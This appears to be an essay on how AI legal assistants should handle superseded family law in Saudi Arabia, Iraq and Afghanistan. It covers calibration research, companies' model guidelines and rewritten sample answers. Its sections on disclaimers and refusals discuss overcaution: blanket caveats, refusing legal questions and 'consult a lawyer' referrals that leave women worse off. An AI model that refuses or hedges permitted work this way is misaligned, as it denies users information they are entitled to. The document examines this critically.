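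GPT-6 Luna's calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, was 0.29. Two specialised decision models scored 0.07 and 0.08 on the same items. Making GPT-6 Luna abstain below 90% confidence substantially reduced its wrong picks, but those picks had an average confidence of 91%, so some must have been above the threshold. Finding a good threshold requires questions with known answers, as the researchers point out, and nobody has such a set for Gulf family law.

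*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested consumer chatbots on legal cases. Accuracy fell on cases under modern statutes, but average confidence stayed between 8.8 out of 10 for Perplexity AI and 9.4 for ChatGPT. Meta AI was wrong while rating its confidence at 9 or more in 31.7% of all cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. (Those figures would fit 19, 9 and 4 such errors in 60 cases, so the sample may be small.) Because these are shares of all cases, they understate how often a highly confident answer was wrong.

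The same pattern appears outside law. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average, most of all on hard tasks, but falls below it on the easiest ones. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) scored 15 leading models on 200 questions, some unanswerable, using the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence gets a penalty of about 0.90, while an answer given with 50% confidence gets 0.25 whether it is right or wrong. Several models did worse than a guesser who reports the true odds of guessing right. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so choosing an assistant's model for its accuracy doesn't ensure that its hedges will be the most reliable.

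A model's stated confidence is still somewhat informative. On questions about software development, *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) found that accuracy rose with confidence in every model tested, although all of them were overconfident. An operator could use low confidence to choose which answers a lawyer reviews first. Answers given with high confidence should still be checked, especially where the rule may have been superseded.

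According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), models' activations contain a well-calibrated estimate of whether an answer is right, but the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. Reading the internal estimate and steering the stated confidence to match made calibration four to seven times better. This fits the earlier finding that activations can reveal outdated facts. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model don't normally have.

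### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, says models should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does (OpenAI, 2025). It calls for more explicit hedges where a mistake could do serious harm, and lists a training cutoff among the causes of uncertainty. In one example, a model asked for the population of Paraguay should search, then give the figure with its source and the day it applies to. Presenting an old census figure as the current population counts as a violation.

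OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. On legal questions, the model should give information with a short disclaimer, but leave definitive advice to a licensed professional.

These rules are weaker than they look. OpenAI places the section on uncertainty at its lowest level of authority, so an operator can override it without meaning to. An instruction to "answer confidently in two sentences" might remove the hedges from a custody answer. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a revision on 18 August 2026 that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", so the details may have changed. The same notes describe a March 2026 model update meant to reduce unnecessary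 caveats, which is welcome if the model can tell them apart from necessary ones, such as the caveat about a travel ban.

Anthropic instructs Claude Opus 5 to say when its knowledge could be out of date and to direct the person to web search. On legal questions, the model should provide facts rather than confident recommendations and mention that it isn't a lawyer. It should keep all caveats brief. These instructions apply to Anthropic's own apps, so an organisation that builds a legal assistant on the model has to write its own.

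*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), the longer Anthropic document behind such instructions, states that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. It lists needless disclaimers, and poor answers to legal questions out of excessive caution, among the faults Claude should avoid. It also says Claude should volunteer information the person would probably want, which supports telling the 23-year-old about travel bans even though she asked only about a passport.

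In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that the constitution is brief and abstract about Anthropic's more specific guidelines, including the limits they set on legal advice. The published instructions for Opus 5 partly answer this, but they cover law and finance together in a single sentence. An outsider can't tell from that sentence whether "you may be able to stay with your children until they are ten" counts as a fact or a recommendation.

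Google puts more of the burden on the reader. In *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, it tells people not to rely on Gemini's answers as legal advice. On a page about its approach to Gemini, Google writes that people asking for information probably want factual answers backed by authoritative sources. Both statements are reasonable, but someone without a lawyer may have nothing else to rely on, and the warning applies equally to every answer Gemini gives.

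### When to search, answer, hedge, ask or decline

All this guidance leaves an operator to decide what the assistant should do with a particular question about family law.

| Action | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The answer depends on current law and a search tool is available | A Saudi woman's passport |
| Answer plainly | An official text or consistent reliable accounts cover the relevant date | A Saudi woman still needs a guardian, or a court in his place, to marry |
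| Hedge | Sources conflict, or one link is unconfirmed | The reported Saudi change on living alone |
| Ask | A missing fact decides which rule applies, and a wrong guess would be costly | Which code governs an Iraqi marriage |
| Decline one point | There is no reliable basis for it, and a guess could do harm | Whether a particular judge in Herat would grant a separation |

An answer may combine several of these. Asking is the hardest to get right. Anthropic instructs Opus 5 to ask at most one question per reply and to attempt an answer first, while OpenAI lets a model ask first if a wrong assumption would do too much harm. A full answer to the Baghdad mother depends on seven facts, but asking her for all of them might drive her away. The assistant can give her the rule under each code and ask only whether she has received any court papers, since that is most likely to change what she does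 next.

The assistant should likewise decline to answer a specific point, and seldom the whole question. Anthropic's instructions on children's medicines are a useful model. Claude has to find the product's official label and check it against another official copy. If it can't, it gives no dose from memory and refers the parent to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor. An operator could adopt a similar rule for ages, deadlines and article numbers. If the assistant had no text supporting "seven" or "ten", it would tell the Baghdad mother that the custody age depends on which code applies and that she needs to find that out, but it wouldn't state either age.

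The comparison is limited because every medicine has a label, whereas the Taliban's spoken orders have no official text. For those orders, a dated report from a named observer has to be enough. Operators also need to state the rule explicitly, because the usual scoring of models rewards guessing.

### Disclaimers, refusals and confident errors

The usual compromise is to answer and add "Laws may change, so please consult a lawyer." A warning added to every answer doesn't help the reader tell a sound answer from an outdated one.

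The invented model from the earlier test shows the difference. It gave a rule in 35 answers, and 14 of those rules were superseded. With a disclaimer on all 35, a reader who sees it still faces a 40% chance that the rule is superseded, the same as without it. Suppose instead that the model hedges 16 answers, 12 of which give a superseded rule. A hedged answer is then outdated 75% of the time and an unhedged one 11% of the time, so the reader knows where to spend her effort. (Refusals need the same comparison, since a raw count can reflect the wording of the prompt, as in the German benchmark.)

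A general disclaimer still has some value because it covers errors nobody foresaw. The company can put it once on the page, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT, and limit hedges in the answer to specific doubts.

No known trial has measured how women asking about guardianship or custody react to either kind of warning, which is a separate question from how well a model is calibrated. A legal aid group could run a small trial by showing volunteers the same answer with no warning, a general disclaimer or a specific hedge. Half of the volunteers would see a correct rule and the rest a superseded one, and each would then describe what she would do next. A good hedge would lead more people to check the superseded rule without leading many more to give up on the correct one.

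Refusing to answer is better than giving a wrong answer only if the woman ends up with something better or at least stays out of danger. OpenAI ranks no answer above a wrong one, but that ranking doesn't account for what happens next. If an assistant refuses to discuss the passport rule, she may ask her father, search the web and find a guide from 2018, or give up.

If the assistant can't find current law for a woman in Herat, refusing to describe the procedure is much better than confidently sending her to court under the old civil code. It would be better still to tell her that the old code no longer applies and that going to court may be dangerous.

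### Errors towards restriction and errors towards freedom

If an assistant overstates what the law lets a woman do, an Afghan wife can be arrested or a Saudi bride left in a void marriage. Erring towards restriction may therefore seem safer, but this assumes that a woman who does nothing comes to no harm.

But a restrictive error can also do damage that is hard to undo. A woman who wrongly believes she needs her father's permission may ask for it and so reveal to him that she plans to leave. The Baghdad mother may needlessly hand over her son. Developers are also less likely to notice these errors, because a woman who never applies for a passport has no rejection to report.

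A simple calculation shows when the difference matters. Let *q* be the probability that she is free to act, *F* the harm from wrongly telling her that she is free, and *R* the harm from wrongly telling her that she isn't. If the assistant had to choose one answer, telling her that she is free would do less expected harm only when

*q* > *F* / (*F* + *R*)

The assistant needs to be more than 50% sure if the two harms are equal, and more than 90% sure if wrongly telling her that she is free would do nine times as much harm. Nobody can measure *F* and *R* precisely, but the formula shows why one fixed level of caution can't suit both a question about a passport in Riyadh and one about a separation in Herat.

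The assistant rarely has to choose one answer, because it can describe both possibilities and identify the step the user can't undo, such as telling her father, leaving the house or giving up her child. That step needs the strongest evidence, whether or not the rule favors her.

### When there is nobody to refer her to

"Consult a local lawyer" is useful advice for a woman who can find and pay for one and visit without her family knowing. The woman in Herat can't enter a court without a male relative, and her husband's parents would probably notice if she went to see a lawyer. Giving her no referral is better than sending her to an office that reports to her guardian or returns her to him, or to a shelter that won't let her leave without his approval.

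Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help when someone wants emotional support, even when this doesn't serve the person, would learn to care more about covering itself than about the person's needs. They also want Claude to refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information whenever someone's life is at risk. In Herat, safety information is probably better, because the authorities may send a woman back to the household she fears.

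Referrals also go out of date. Anthropic instructs Opus 5 to steer people away from an American eating disorder helpline that has been permanently disconnected. For the same reason, the assistant should date any phone number it gives for a women's legal aid office in Kabul or Baghdad, and should never give one from memory.

If there is no safe referral, the assistant should say so rather than give her the address of an office she can't visit. It can't replace legal help, but it can still give her the name and number of the decree in her own language, so that someone she trusts can ask a lawyer about it without identifying her. It can also tell her which steps carry the most risk.

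### Three poor answers rewritten

The answers below assume that the assistant searched on 5 December 2026 and found the laws and reports described in the country sections.

**Saudi passport.** The 23-year-old woman asks whether she needs her father's permission. A poor answer is: "In Saudi Arabia, women need a male guardian's permission to get a passport. Laws may change, so please speak to your guardian or a lawyer." A better one is:

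> No, at 23 you can get a Saudi passport without your father's permission. Under the interior minister's regulation of 18 August 2019, only people under 21 need it. I checked on 5 December 2026 and found no later change, but I relied on published reports because I couldn't find the regulation itself. A passport doesn't guarantee that you can leave, because your father may still be able to ask a court to ban you from travelling. You can confirm the passport rule with the passport department instead of asking him.

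The new first sentence corrects the superseded rule, and the age limit prevents her from passing the answer on to her 19-year-old sister. The hedge is now specific to the missing official text, whereas the old disclaimer cast vague doubt on everything. The second paragraph covers the difference between having a passport and being able to use it. Removing the advice to speak to her guardian may improve her safety the most.

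**Iraqi custody.** The mother in Baghdad writes that she and her ex-husband are Shia, registered their marriage in 2016 and divorced in 2024. Her ex-husband wants their eight-year-old son, and she also has a daughter of five. A poor answer is: "Under Iraq's new Personal Status Code, custody passes to the father at seven, so your son should live with him. I am not a lawyer." A better one is:

> Your son doesn't have to move to his father just because he is over seven. Unless a court has applied the Ja'fari code to your marriage, the 1959 Personal Status Law still governs it. Under that law, both children can stay with you until they are ten, and a court can extend this to 15. The Ja'fari code took effect on 6 October 2025 and gives the father custody from seven. Your ex-husband may be able to ask a court to apply it without your consent, and reports conflict on what happens if you object.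 If a court did apply it, you would also lose custody if you remarried. I checked this on 5 December 2026. The court that registered your marriage should be able to tell you whether he has filed a request. You can ask to see a court order before you hand over your son. Have you received any court papers?

The poor answer is up to date and cites a real code, but it applies that code to a marriage that nobody has transferred to it. The rewrite starts with the decision she faces this week, then gives the event that would reverse the answer, which a model with older knowledge would leave out. It hedges only the point on which accounts disagree, so the hedge doesn't weaken the rest. Its one closing question could reveal a hearing she needs to prepare for.

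**Afghan separation.** The woman in Herat writes that her husband left for Iran four years ago, sends no money and refuses to divorce her. A poor answer is: "Under the Afghan Civil Code, you can seek a separation after three years of absence. File a petition at the family court and contact a women's rights organisation for support." A better one is:

> Leaving the house or going to court could put you in danger, and I haven't found a legal route that is clearly safe. The old rule that allowed separation after three years' absence no longer applies. Under the Taliban's Decree No. 18, published on 14 May 2026, a court can't end a marriage on the grounds that the husband has left or sends no money. Under Decree No. 12 of January 2026, a wife who repeatedly leaves home without her husband's permission or a religious reason can go to prison for three months. The marriage can still end if your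 husband pronounces a divorce, or agrees to one in return for payment. Some lawyers have found other ways, usually with a sympathetic judge, but asking about them could expose you. It would be safer for someone you trust to ask a lawyer in Herat, without giving your name, than to go yourself. I checked this on 5 December 2026, using UN reports and an unofficial translation, and judges in Herat may act differently. Anyone else who uses your phone may be able to read this.

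The warning comes first because she might act on the first thing that looks like a procedure. It describes the danger and leaves the decision to her, which is consistent with both companies' preference for information over definitive legal advice. The answer also names the old rule because she may have heard it from a neighbour or read it on a page that is still online. The two remaining options depend on her husband, and the answer doesn't present them as rights. It suggests an enquiry that somebody else could make for her, rather than an organisation she may be unable to reach.
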